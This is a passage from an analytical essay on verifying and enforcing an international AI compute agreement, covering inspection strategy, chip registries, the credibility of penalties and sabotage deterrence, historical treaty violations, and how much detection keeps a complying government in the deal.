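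Both shapes could occur under an AI agreement. Working through a list of suspicious buildings is probably concave, because inspectors start with the best leads and each further visit adds less. Counting the chips in a very large data center may be convex, since inspectors who count half the halls learn little about the other half. Inspectors might therefore spread their search for undeclared sites widely, but count every chip in a few randomly chosen data centers. Avenhaus and Kilgour warn that fixing the distribution of effort in advance can waste much of it, so a treaty that promised every member the same number of inspector-days could be inefficient.

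### Keeping some visits in reserve

Inspectors with a yearly quota of visits also have to decide when to use them. In von Stengel's model, described earlier for a single visit a year, the best schedule depends on how many visits and months remain. With three visits, twelve months and a penalty equal to the gain, the inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of 22 percent. If the inspector uses a visit that month, the probability for the second month falls to 16 percent to preserve the remaining two. Otherwise, it rises to 24 percent.

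More visits per year reduce what a violator can expect to gain by waiting until the quota runs out. With one visit a year, the violator still gets about 85 percent of the gain from the violation on average. That falls to 55 percent with three visits and 18 percent with six. These numbers apply to a violation that takes a month and that only a visit in the same month would catch, such as a brief forbidden job in a declared data center.

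When a hidden cluster stays in place for years, the main reason to keep visits in reserve is that better leads may arrive later. If inspectors use up their quota on weak flags by March, they cannot follow up a whistleblower's report in June. One solution is to set separate quotas for routine visits and visits prompted by new evidence. Another is to let inspectors exceed the quota when several independent sources point to the same site.

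### Shrinking the pool with declarations and registries

Testing fewer sites may be the most effective way to reduce false alarms. Suppose declarations and chip records allow inspectors to rule out 4,800 of the 5,000 data centers. Among the remaining 200, the same test would raise four false alarms instead of 100, and a flag would be correct 18 percent of the time. If inspectors required two independent positive results before flagging a site, a flag would be correct 91 percent of the time.

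This works only if the hidden cluster is among the 200. Inspectors could wrongly rule out the building that houses it if the government submits false declarations. A 10 percent chance of this error lowers the overall chance of detection with two tests from 81 to 73 percent. Inspectors should therefore keep visiting a few of the sites they have ruled out.

Scher and colleagues would go further and move AI chips into a limited number of declared, monitored facilities. They expect that other countries could easily confirm this for large data centers, which intelligence agencies probably already know about. An international technical body would coordinate oversight of smaller ones. Once a country has finished moving its chips, no building outside the system should contain a large group of them.

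Requiring owners to declare every large group of AI chips would make violations easier to prove. Inspectors who found 10,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse would only need to count them, because the chips would be a violation whatever they were computing. Without the rule, inspectors would have to establish what the chips were computing. The rule would lower the chance of wrongful punishment and the amount of secret information inspectors need to see.

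A chip registry lets inspectors start from missing hardware instead of suspicious buildings. If 20,000 chips left a factory and never arrived at a declared site, inspectors can question the buyer, shipper and insurer, which may lead them to a handful of addresses. The registry also keeps the pool of suspected sites from growing again, since a new data center would not come under suspicion just for being large and giving off a lot of heat.

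Registries and declarations also produce false alarms, because companies lose track of equipment and fill in forms wrongly. If 1 percent of 5,000 operators made a mistake, inspectors would have 50 discrepancies to explain, half as many as the test in the opening example produced. An agreement could give operators a few months to correct their declarations without penalty, but a government with a hidden project could use that time to finish it. A shorter period for large discrepancies would limit that risk, since a company is much less likely to misplace 10,000 chips than ten.

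## Whether the penalty would be imposed

A government that expects inspectors to find its hidden cluster may build it anyway if it doubts that anyone will do much about it. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in *After Detection—What?* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). Most of the debate at the time was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé argued that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*).

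The formula for the required detection probability p* has so far assumed that others always stop and punish a violator they discover in time. Let r be the chance that they actually do so, and suppose that otherwise the project continues and the violator keeps its gain. Cheating is then worth, on average,

(1 − pr)G − prL − K,

and the required detection probability becomes

p* = (G − K) / (r(G + L)).

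Halving r therefore doubles p*. With the project cost K at zero, p* takes these values:

| Chance of a response, r | Penalty equal to the gain | 4 times the gain | 19 times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 75% | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| 50% | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| 25% | impossible | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | impossible | impossible | 50% |

"Impossible" means that p* is above 100 percent, so even perfect monitoring would not deter the government. If the penalty is four times the gain, this happens when r falls below 20 percent. As with p, deterrence depends on the violator's own estimate of r, and that estimate probably depends on how others treated earlier violators.

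### Stopping a project without punishing it

Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have had without the agreement. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. He thought restorative measures would be a weak deterrent, because a cheater who expects nothing worse can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, a country had to show that it would accept both a heavier defense burden and the risk of a faster arms race.

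Responses to a hidden cluster can also be incomplete. Others may destroy the cluster without punishing the government, in which case the penalty L is zero and p* is (G − K)/(rG). If they impose sanctions but the project still succeeds, the government keeps the gain and p* is (G − K)/(rL). The table assumes that others always respond and that the project costs a fifth of the gain.

| Response | Penalty 4 times the gain | Penalty a quarter of the gain |
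|---|---|---|
| Stop the project and punish the government | 16% | 64% |
| Punish the government only | 20% | impossible |
| Stop the project only | 80% | 80% |

A heavy penalty provides most of the deterrence, and stopping the project adds little. But when the gain is much larger than any penalty, only stopping the project can deter the government, so monitoring has to be very good.

### The available penalties

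The easiest response is for the other side to resume its own AI development. This threat is believable because a government that has just learned of a rival's secret project will want to catch up anyway. But this response only aims to restore the balance, and the violator starts the new race with a lead. The violator does lose the benefits of the agreement, but these may not be worth much if the agreement looks fragile. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the AI Futures Project's own analysis of *AI 2040* gives a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

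Sanctions can punish a government, but the countries that impose them also lose trade. Iklé expected sanctions to work better against cautious violators than adventurous ones. He also expected them to be hard to sustain, because the injured country would often care more about other policies. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to an agreement in the 1990s. But North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and the UN sanctions that followed did not end its programme.

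Other countries could also cut off the violator's supply of AI chips. Hendrycks and Khoja (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025) think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. This would not stop a hidden cluster from running on the chips it already has, but it would hurt a country that imports its chips and expects to need many more. It would matter less to a country that makes its own chips, or under an agreement that had already stopped chip production.

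Sabotage and military strikes can stop the project directly. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases are weak evidence of whether the United States or China would bomb the other's data centers, because both have nuclear weapons and Iran and Iraq did not.

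### Enforcement in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft treaty, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer does not settle the matter, the complaint can go to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

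The Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Each could also veto a challenge inspection on its own territory. The Council's penalties are therefore most credible against other countries, although the United States and China are the countries most likely to be able to run a large hidden project.

The draft relies on a different article to act against the two leading powers. That article lets any party with credible evidence take Protective Actions on its own, and other parties promise not to retaliate if those actions are measured. The state that acts must publish its reasons and stop once the danger has passed, and it may not use the action to seize territory or change a regime. These limits should make war less likely, but they also mean that Protective Actions mostly stop a project without punishing the government behind it.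 Any real punishment would have to come from sanctions.

A violator could not escape the penalty by leaving the treaty. It would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips during that year. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers are hard to enforce in practice, and cite North Korea's withdrawal as an example.

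### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence that could work without a treaty. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, although MAIM relies on the threat of acting first rather than retaliating after an attack. Rivals would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and eventually wider hostilities.

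If governments believed this threat, r would be close to 100 percent, since no council has to agree and the saboteur does not have to identify itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the condition that each side must be able to see and sabotage what the other is doing.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to AI progress because a better algorithm can matter more. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. A country might therefore miss a rival's breakthrough, or see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Arnold also worries that each side will expect the other to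 strike first and so will want to act sooner.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) questions whether sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers who notice that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two series of war games the essay mentions, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed but never halted them. If sabotage only delays a project, deterring a government that hopes for world dominance would require threatening targets other than AI, which carries a higher risk of war.

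Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise another objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses the project, just as it would if it carried on and was sabotaged. Sabotage therefore adds no further loss, so L is zero. Even if sabotage always worked, a government whose project costs a fifth of its gain would have to face an 80 percent chance of detection to be deterred.

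Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that poor visibility would tempt rivals to attack in any case, and that agreed steps of escalation would at least make the attacks more predictable. They expect the automated research that leads to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They add that a determined violator would have to spend heavily on protecting its project from sabotage, which would reveal its intentions and invite a harsher response.

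This reply partly answers Rehman and colleagues, because the cost of protection raises K and the harsher response raises L. It is a weaker answer to Arnold, because even if an uncontrolled race would cause as many mistaken attacks, a government still has to decide whether its evidence justifies an attack.

An agreement on chips would make that decision easier. MIRI recommends drawing the line earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of computing power, where others can see whether someone has crossed it. A duty to declare every large cluster would draw such a line. Governments would still have to find a hidden cluster, and they might then face a well-protected site. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

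### How long responses took in two cases

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. According to American officials, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, around 2008. They suspected a violation by 2011 and raised it with Moscow in 2013. Russia denied breaking the treaty. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister to reporters and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometers, just below the banned range.

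Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after the United States threatened air strikes over a nerve gas attack near Damascus. The threat partly worked, since Syria gave up the chemicals it declared. But reports of chlorine attacks began in April 2014, and UN-backed investigators blamed Syrian government forces for two of them in August 2016. Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions six months later.

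| Step | Russia's missile | Syria's chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence | About 2008 | April 2014 |
| Official finding of responsibility | July 2014 | August 2016 |
| First American sanctions over the violation | December 2017 | January 2017 |
| Strongest response | American withdrawal, August 2019 | American, British and French missile strikes, April 2018 |
| From first evidence to strongest response | 11 years | 4 years |

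The response in the INF case was the restorative kind that Iklé thought weak. The United States freed itself to build similar missiles, and Russia kept the ones it had already deployed. According to Scher and colleagues, Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either.

In Syria, the military response depended on the attack. The American strike in April 2017 came three days after a nerve gas attack that killed more than 80 people, and the strikes of April 2018 came a week after the attack on Douma. Chlorine attacks with fewer deaths drew no military response. By early 2023, international investigators had attributed nine chemical attacks since Syria joined the convention to Syrian government forces, and two of them had led to air strikes. If a government took r to be two in nine, and its penalty was four times its gain, p* would be 90 percent. Even that estimate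 is generous, because the 2017 strike did not end the attacks.

An eighteen-month AI project would have finished long before either of these responses. But neither violation threatened to make the United States powerless, and governments can move faster when they feel in danger themselves. Israel, acting alone against a much weaker neighbor, bombed Syria's secret reactor in September 2007, about six months after obtaining photographs from inside it. Disputes between the superpowers, however, followed the slower pattern. In 1983, American satellites spotted a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Heritage Foundation complained later in the 1980s that Washington was still debating how to respond, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989.

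### Certainty and severity

A threat of heavier punishment may deter less if it is harder to believe. Suppose a government faces a penalty of four times its gain and sees a 60 percent chance that others would impose it, which makes p* 33 percent. Others then threaten military strikes, which would raise the penalty to nine times the gain. If the government sees only a 25 percent chance that they would carry out the strikes, p* rises to 40 percent. The heavier threat lowers p* only if r stays above 30 percent.

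A threat is believable when the punishing state would lose less by carrying it out than by letting the violation stand. Suppose the risks of a strike amount to a loss of 30. A state that would lose 20 from a rival's success will not strike, whatever it said beforehand, but a state that would lose 1,000 would find the strike worth the risk. Very heavy penalties are therefore most credible between governments that truly fear superintelligence, and least credible for smaller violations, such as a cluster slightly over the limit.

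Making the penalty more likely also lowers p* more than making it larger by the same proportion. If the penalty equals the gain and r is 50 percent, p* is 100 percent. Doubling the penalty lowers p* to 67 percent, while doubling r lowers it to 50 percent. This is because a higher r makes the violator more likely both to lose the gain and to suffer the penalty, while a higher L only makes the penalty larger.

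Research on crime supports the same conclusion. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much more consistent evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime than that longer sentences do. Longer sentences can still have some effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated in 2007 that California's "three strikes" law, which threatened repeat offenders with 25 years to life, cut felony arrests among people with two strikes by 17 to 20 percent. Certainty of punishment also does not always reduce crime. A Hawaiian program that gave probationers a short, almost automatic jail term for each violation greatly reduced new arrests in a 2009 trial, but a later trial of the same approach at four sites on the US mainland found no overall reduction.

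These findings apply only partly to governments. Many offenders act on impulse and do not know what sentence they risk, while a government planning a cluster for years can study the likely penalties. Severity should therefore matter more to governments. Nagin also stresses that the evidence on certainty is mostly about the chance of arrest. Police can usually hand an arrested person to a court that can punish them at little loss to itself. Among states, it is doubtful that punishment would follow detection, so studies of policing may be more informative about p than about r.

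### Waiting for better evidence

A government that has found a suspicious building must weigh the harm of punishing an innocent country against the harm of letting a violator continue. If both are equally bad, it should act once guilt is more likely than not. If wrongful punishment is four times as bad, it should wait until it is 80 percent sure. A mistaken air strike does far more harm than a mistaken request for a visit, so heavier penalties require stronger evidence, which takes time to collect.

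The accused government can exploit this by offering innocent explanations. Allies may also welcome a reason not to act. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to convince them that Soviet forces and their proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia, and how later American claims about Iran and a factory in Sudan met similar doubts. Some of the doubt was sincere, but Roberts adds that disputing the evidence was also more convenient than joining in punishment. Countries not endangered by a violation have especially little reason to help punish it.

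*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, models a related problem. Several countries might attack a defender, which sees only an unreliable signal of who did it and wants to retaliate only against the guilty. If one country becomes more aggressive, it attracts more suspicion, and the others can attack more safely. In this model, fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence, but demanding too much certainty before retaliating can weaken deterrence. The defender does better if it can commit in advance to how it will retaliate, but not by committing to retaliate more harshly after every signal, however weak.

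The model suits cyberattacks better than clusters, because a large cluster is usually on the territory of the government responsible for it. Attribution is harder if a company owns the chips and the government denies knowing about them, or if the cluster is in a third country. In these cases, waiting for proof of who gave the order could use up the time left to stop the project. Acting on weaker evidence raises r but also the chance of wrongful punishment, which weakens deterrence by reducing the benefit of complying.

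### Deciding on the penalty in advance

The chance of a response, r, probably falls as a hidden project nears a decisive advantage. A government with unfinished but powerful AI may be able to defend its cluster or threaten serious cyberattacks in return. Once it has the decisive advantage, nobody can punish it, and r is zero. Suppose others would respond 90 percent of the time to a discovery in the first half of the search period and 30 percent in the second half. If discovery is equally likely in either half, r averages 60 percent, and a penalty of four times the gain gives a p* of 33 percent instead of 20 percent. The danger also becomes more obvious over time, which could raise r, but by then less time remains to respond.

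Governments can shorten the debate by agreeing on the penalty before anyone cheats. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a "snapback" procedure that let any remaining party bring back UN sanctions in 30 days, without a veto by any permanent member of the Security Council. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the United States had left it. Britain, France and Germany did not start the procedure until August 2025, six years after the breaches began, and the sanctions then returned on schedule a month later.

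Hardware could speed up the penalty even further. Scher and colleagues mention chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a license, and switches inside declared clusters that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. *AI 2040* includes a similar standoff called "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's computing power if it accepts losing its own.

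In an exchange with a critic, a member of the AI Futures Project called even this loosely structured arrangement a significant improvement over the status quo. The critic replied that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but experts would disagree about whether a dangerous AI project was under way. A government might also trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, for example because its economy depends less on AI than its rival's. Friedman also objects that deliberately exposed data centers would tempt each side to strike first during a false alarm.

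These switches would also work only on chips that inspectors know about. Shutting down a violator's declared data centers would punish the government but leave the hidden cluster running. The threat of a shutdown would therefore deter a government only if it valued its declared chips more than what it could gain from the hidden cluster.

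## How much detection the complying side needs to stay in the agreement

Monitoring that deters a rival may still fail to reassure a complying government, because inspectors who find nothing may have missed a hidden cluster. How much the government is reassured depends on how likely it thought such a cluster was before the search.

Suppose the government initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is cheating, and the detection probability p is 50 percent. In 100 such situations, 20 rivals would be cheating and inspectors would expose 10 of them. Inspectors would find nothing in the other 90 cases, 10 of which involve a hidden cluster, so finding nothing lowers the government's estimate of the chance of cheating to 10 in 90, or about 11 percent. If p is 80 percent, inspectors miss 4 of the 20 cheating rivals, and the estimate falls to 4 in 84, or about 5 percent.

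In general, a starting belief q becomes q(1 − p)/(1 − qp) after a search that finds nothing.

| Starting belief in cheating | After nothing found, p = 50% | p = 80% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 95% | 90% | 79% | 49% |

Some people start near the bottom row. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, assumes the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that AI rules were not obeyed in China, and compares this with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union under nuclear arms control. Someone who starts out 95 percent sure of cheating would need a p of 99.7 percent for finding nothing to lower that to 5 percent. The German precedent is less discouraging than it sounds, because British and French officials thought the Allies' very intrusive inspections there had worked while they lasted,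 according to Coe and Vaynman.

Reassurance also takes time. At a detection rate of 0.4 a year, p reaches 80 percent only after four years. After six months without a discovery, a belief of 20 percent has fallen only to 17 percent. At the rate of 0.13 estimated from earlier weapons programmes, the belief is still 13 percent after four years. By then, any undetected project is also four years closer to its goal.

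The government's starting belief that the rival is cheating should depend on the monitoring. Take the earlier rival, whose p* is 20 percent with a probability of 70 percent, and 80 percent otherwise. If p is 50 percent, the rival cheats if its p* is 80 percent, so the starting belief is 30 percent, and finding nothing lowers it to 18 percent. If p is above 80 percent and the rival knows it, the rival has no reason to cheat in either case, so the government can be fairly confident of compliance before anyone has searched. A secret surveillance capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, but it can still reassure the government that owns it.

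If the searching side has little confidence in its own p, it can keep suspecting a state that has stopped its weapons programmes, as happened with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet American intelligence concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that it was still pursuing such weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, these conclusions rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was known to be good at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise analysts. In effect they put p near zero, so finding nothing barely changed their belief.

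### Whether 5 percent is low enough

Let V be how much better off the government is inside the agreement than outside it if the rival is honest, and let D be how much worse off it is inside if the rival is cheating. The government should stay if the odds that the rival is honest are at least D to V. If it initially believes there is a 20 percent chance that the rival is cheating, and a search then finds nothing, the odds that the rival is honest are 8 to 1 when the detection probability p is 50 percent, and 20 to 1 when p is 80 percent. If D is 100 times V, p must be at least 96 percent for the government to stay.

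A detection probability (p) of 50 percent would deter a rival whose gain from cheating equals its penalty if caught, but the complying government would still leave the agreement if D is more than eight times V.

When the government fears that its rival will win a decisive advantage, D looks almost unlimited, but it should count only the losses that leaving the agreement would have avoided. Leaving also has risks, because the rival might win the open race, or either side might lose control of its AI.

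*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of *AI 2040*, puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent with a well-run ten-year slowdown and 20 percent with no slowdown. If a government accepts these figures and assumes that a rival's cheating would leave no chance at all, V is 75 percentage points and D is 20. The government should then stay unless it thinks the probability that the rival is cheating is at least 79 percent. If it instead puts the chance of a great future with no slowdown at 90 percent, V is only 5 points and D is 90, and it should leave once it thinks the probability of cheating is just over 5 percent.

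These are one person's guesses, and a government may care more about its own power than about a great future for everyone. Still, they suggest that whether 5 percent is tolerable depends mostly on how dangerous the government thinks racing is. A government that greatly fears a race can tolerate a lot of suspicion, while one that joined the agreement half-heartedly may need better monitoring than anyone can offer.

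### Insurance projects

A worried government can also stay in the agreement and start a small secret project in case the other side is cheating. In the payoffs below, a government loses 20 if it is the only one without such a project. If it runs one while its rival complies, it loses 1 because of the expense and the risk of getting caught. If both run one, each loses 5 because the agreement no longer restrains them much. Each cell gives the first government's payoff, then the second's.

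| | Second government complies | Second government insures |
|---|---|---|
| First government complies | 0, 0 | −20, −1 |
| First government insures | −1, −20 | −5, −5 |

Neither government wants to insure if it is sure that the other complies, but insuring becomes the better choice once it thinks there is more than about a 6 percent chance that the other has a project. If a government starts with an estimate of 20 percent and detects no project, its estimate falls below that level when the detection probability p is 80 percent, but not when p is 50 percent.

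The other government can make the same calculation. If it realizes that its rival is still 11 percent suspicious and has therefore probably started a project, it should start one too. The first government's mistaken fear then becomes correct, even though neither government wanted an advantage. A government that fully trusts its rival may even start a project as insurance because it suspects that the rival doesn't trust it.

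Once both sides have hidden projects, good monitoring can end the agreement. If each side has an independent 80 percent chance of finding the other's project, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one will be found. That project will look like an attempt to win, and the side that finds it will have a hard time checking the owner's claim that it was only insurance.

An agreement could openly allow some insurance. Under *AI 2040*, each side keeps a declared stock of computing power in "cold storage" to fall back on if the deal fails. A declared stock weakens the case for a secret one, but it protects a country only if that country learns of the cheating in time. The stocks would also be unequal, because they would match the balance before the deal, when China had a tenth of America's computing power. By 2040 the deal would have raised that to more than half, so China would have more to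 lose from a breakdown.

### The dispute over stability in *AI 2040*

The critic who expects researchers to find a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware wanted to keep AI research from the public, while China and the United States each kept officials and researchers constantly present in the other's laboratories. Another participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* pointed out that each government could then secretly run many superintelligences. The deal would survive only if each feared losing control enough not to run them, even knowing that the other might be doing so undetected. The participant thought this possible but said it would take much more fear than signing the deal.

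The critic had no real answer to this and valued secrecy mainly because it would delay the discovery. Even if only the two governments had such a method, the critic put the probability of human extinction within three years at 95 percent.

The participant who expected frightened governments not to cheat also argued that countries sometimes honor their commitments even when they would benefit from breaking them. The reply was that the agreement would then depend on honor and transparency rather than fear. This makes the hopeful view hard to rely on, because one government can't observe another's sense of honor.

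The AI Futures Project is more worried about the deal failing than about successful cheating. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of its members estimated that a covert project had about a 10 percent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, far below the roughly even chance that the deal breaks down. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, higher, at about 20 percent. It rates a failed deal as only slightly better than a successful covert project, so failure is the larger risk overall. Deals fail for many reasons, but if suspicion is a common one, monitoring good enough to deter cheating could still leave enough suspicion to end the deal.

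Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the deal would become less stable every year because the computing power it permits would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI research about five times faster. From this, Forethought calculates that a process taking a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040. A government that feared its rival might start would be tempted to start first. This danger comes mainly from declared chips, but it makes any remaining doubt about the rival more frightening.

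The scenario's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, but Forethought doubts that either side would go through with it. If the United States broke the deal, China could join the race instead of retaliating, and both countries would keep the data centers that retaliation would destroy. Forethought suggests holding computing power down while letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms, because governments would find it easier to add chips later than to destroy chips they already have. But hidden clusters can use better algorithms too. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer and remains sympathetic to the plan overall.

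### When reassurance requires too much access

A suspicious government will ask for more inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors need enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more from exploiting what it has learned than from keeping the deal. If the minimum access exceeds the maximum, no agreement is possible. If inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, some workable level of access always exists, and it is always short of perfect detection. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman find that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

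In the model, each side knows the other's payoffs, so a government that can detect enough cheating to deter its rival needs no further reassurance. Real governments have to guess these payoffs, which raises the minimum detection needed and makes agreement harder than the model implies.

Iraq refused access for reasons that had little to do with weapons. The office responsible for hiding its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials nevertheless took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of guilt.

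How much a refusal proves depends on how often an innocent government would refuse. Suppose a guilty government refuses 90 percent of the time. If innocent governments refuse only 10 percent of the time, a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 20 percent to 69 percent. If they refuse 60 percent of the time because they have other secrets to protect, the probability rises only to 27 percent.

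Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst where the limited technology resembles civilian technology and sits beside other secrets. Data centers meet the first condition, since the same chips can run a permitted service or a forbidden training run. They are more likely to meet the second if they serve an army or an intelligence agency, whose secrets are more like those Iraq was protecting, than if they hold only trade secrets. The conflict is probably also worse for China than for the United States, because less is publicly known about China.

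A violator would probably hide a cluster where inspectors are least likely to find it. If monitoring would expose a cluster 90 percent of the time in a commercial building but 40 percent of the time on a closed military base, the relevant detection probability is 40 percent. If the complying side initially sees a 20 percent chance that a hidden cluster exists, finding nothing lowers that estimate only to 13 percent. The 2015 Iran deal had a similar gap. It provided for close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice, arguing that Iran might have found full access too dangerous to accept.

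### Checking compliance without seeing the secrets

Better tools can reduce the conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile facilities, then realized that it couldn't accept them itself. The 1987 INF Treaty provided for narrower inspections instead. At one missile plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Americans knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the arrangement good enough.

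Harack and colleagues think something similar could work for AI. They conclude that nobody can verify compliance with rules about data center computations today, but that a few years of serious effort could make it possible. One of their schemes combines special monitoring hardware in each data center with a separate data center, checked by both sides, that would analyze the records without exposing them. The forecast in Astral Codex Ten is shorter, at one to two years for the technology for *AI 2040*. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the scenario.

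The individual methods still have gaps:

- **Rerunning a sample of the work.** Inspectors record what goes in and out of the chips and repeat a small part of it on a separate machine. If they supply the machine, it might leak secrets. Physical isolation might hold the leak to about a kilobit per second, at which a model with a trillion parameters would take some 250 years to get out. A valuable algorithm could get out in minutes. If the inspected side supplies the machine, its secrets are safer, but inspectors can check much less.
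- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** These show mathematically that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its contents. In one small experiment, producing the proof took over a million times as long as the computation. Random sampling could make this affordable, since a data center that spent 0.1 percent of its capacity on proofs could cover one computation in a billion. Researchers disagree about whether the cost per proof would be far higher for realistic workloads.
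- **Wiping memory.** Regular wipes would stop chips from accumulating the results of forbidden training. In a first test by Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

The parties also have to choose how much to publish, because openness can reassure a rival but also help a hidden project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates the effect of three policies.

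| Policy | Progress that leaks to covert projects | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Publish almost all code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors release agreed reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors send only a periodic yes-or-no signal | 7% | 0% |

A yes-or-no signal might be enough to show a rival that a declared site is complying, but neither it nor the methods above provide any information about a site that inspectors don't know exists. To settle a suspicion about a military base, someone has to find out whether it has a large number of AI chips, and the host has to allow that. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A government that had done so would have less reason to refuse a visit, and others could reasonably treat a refusal as more suspicious.
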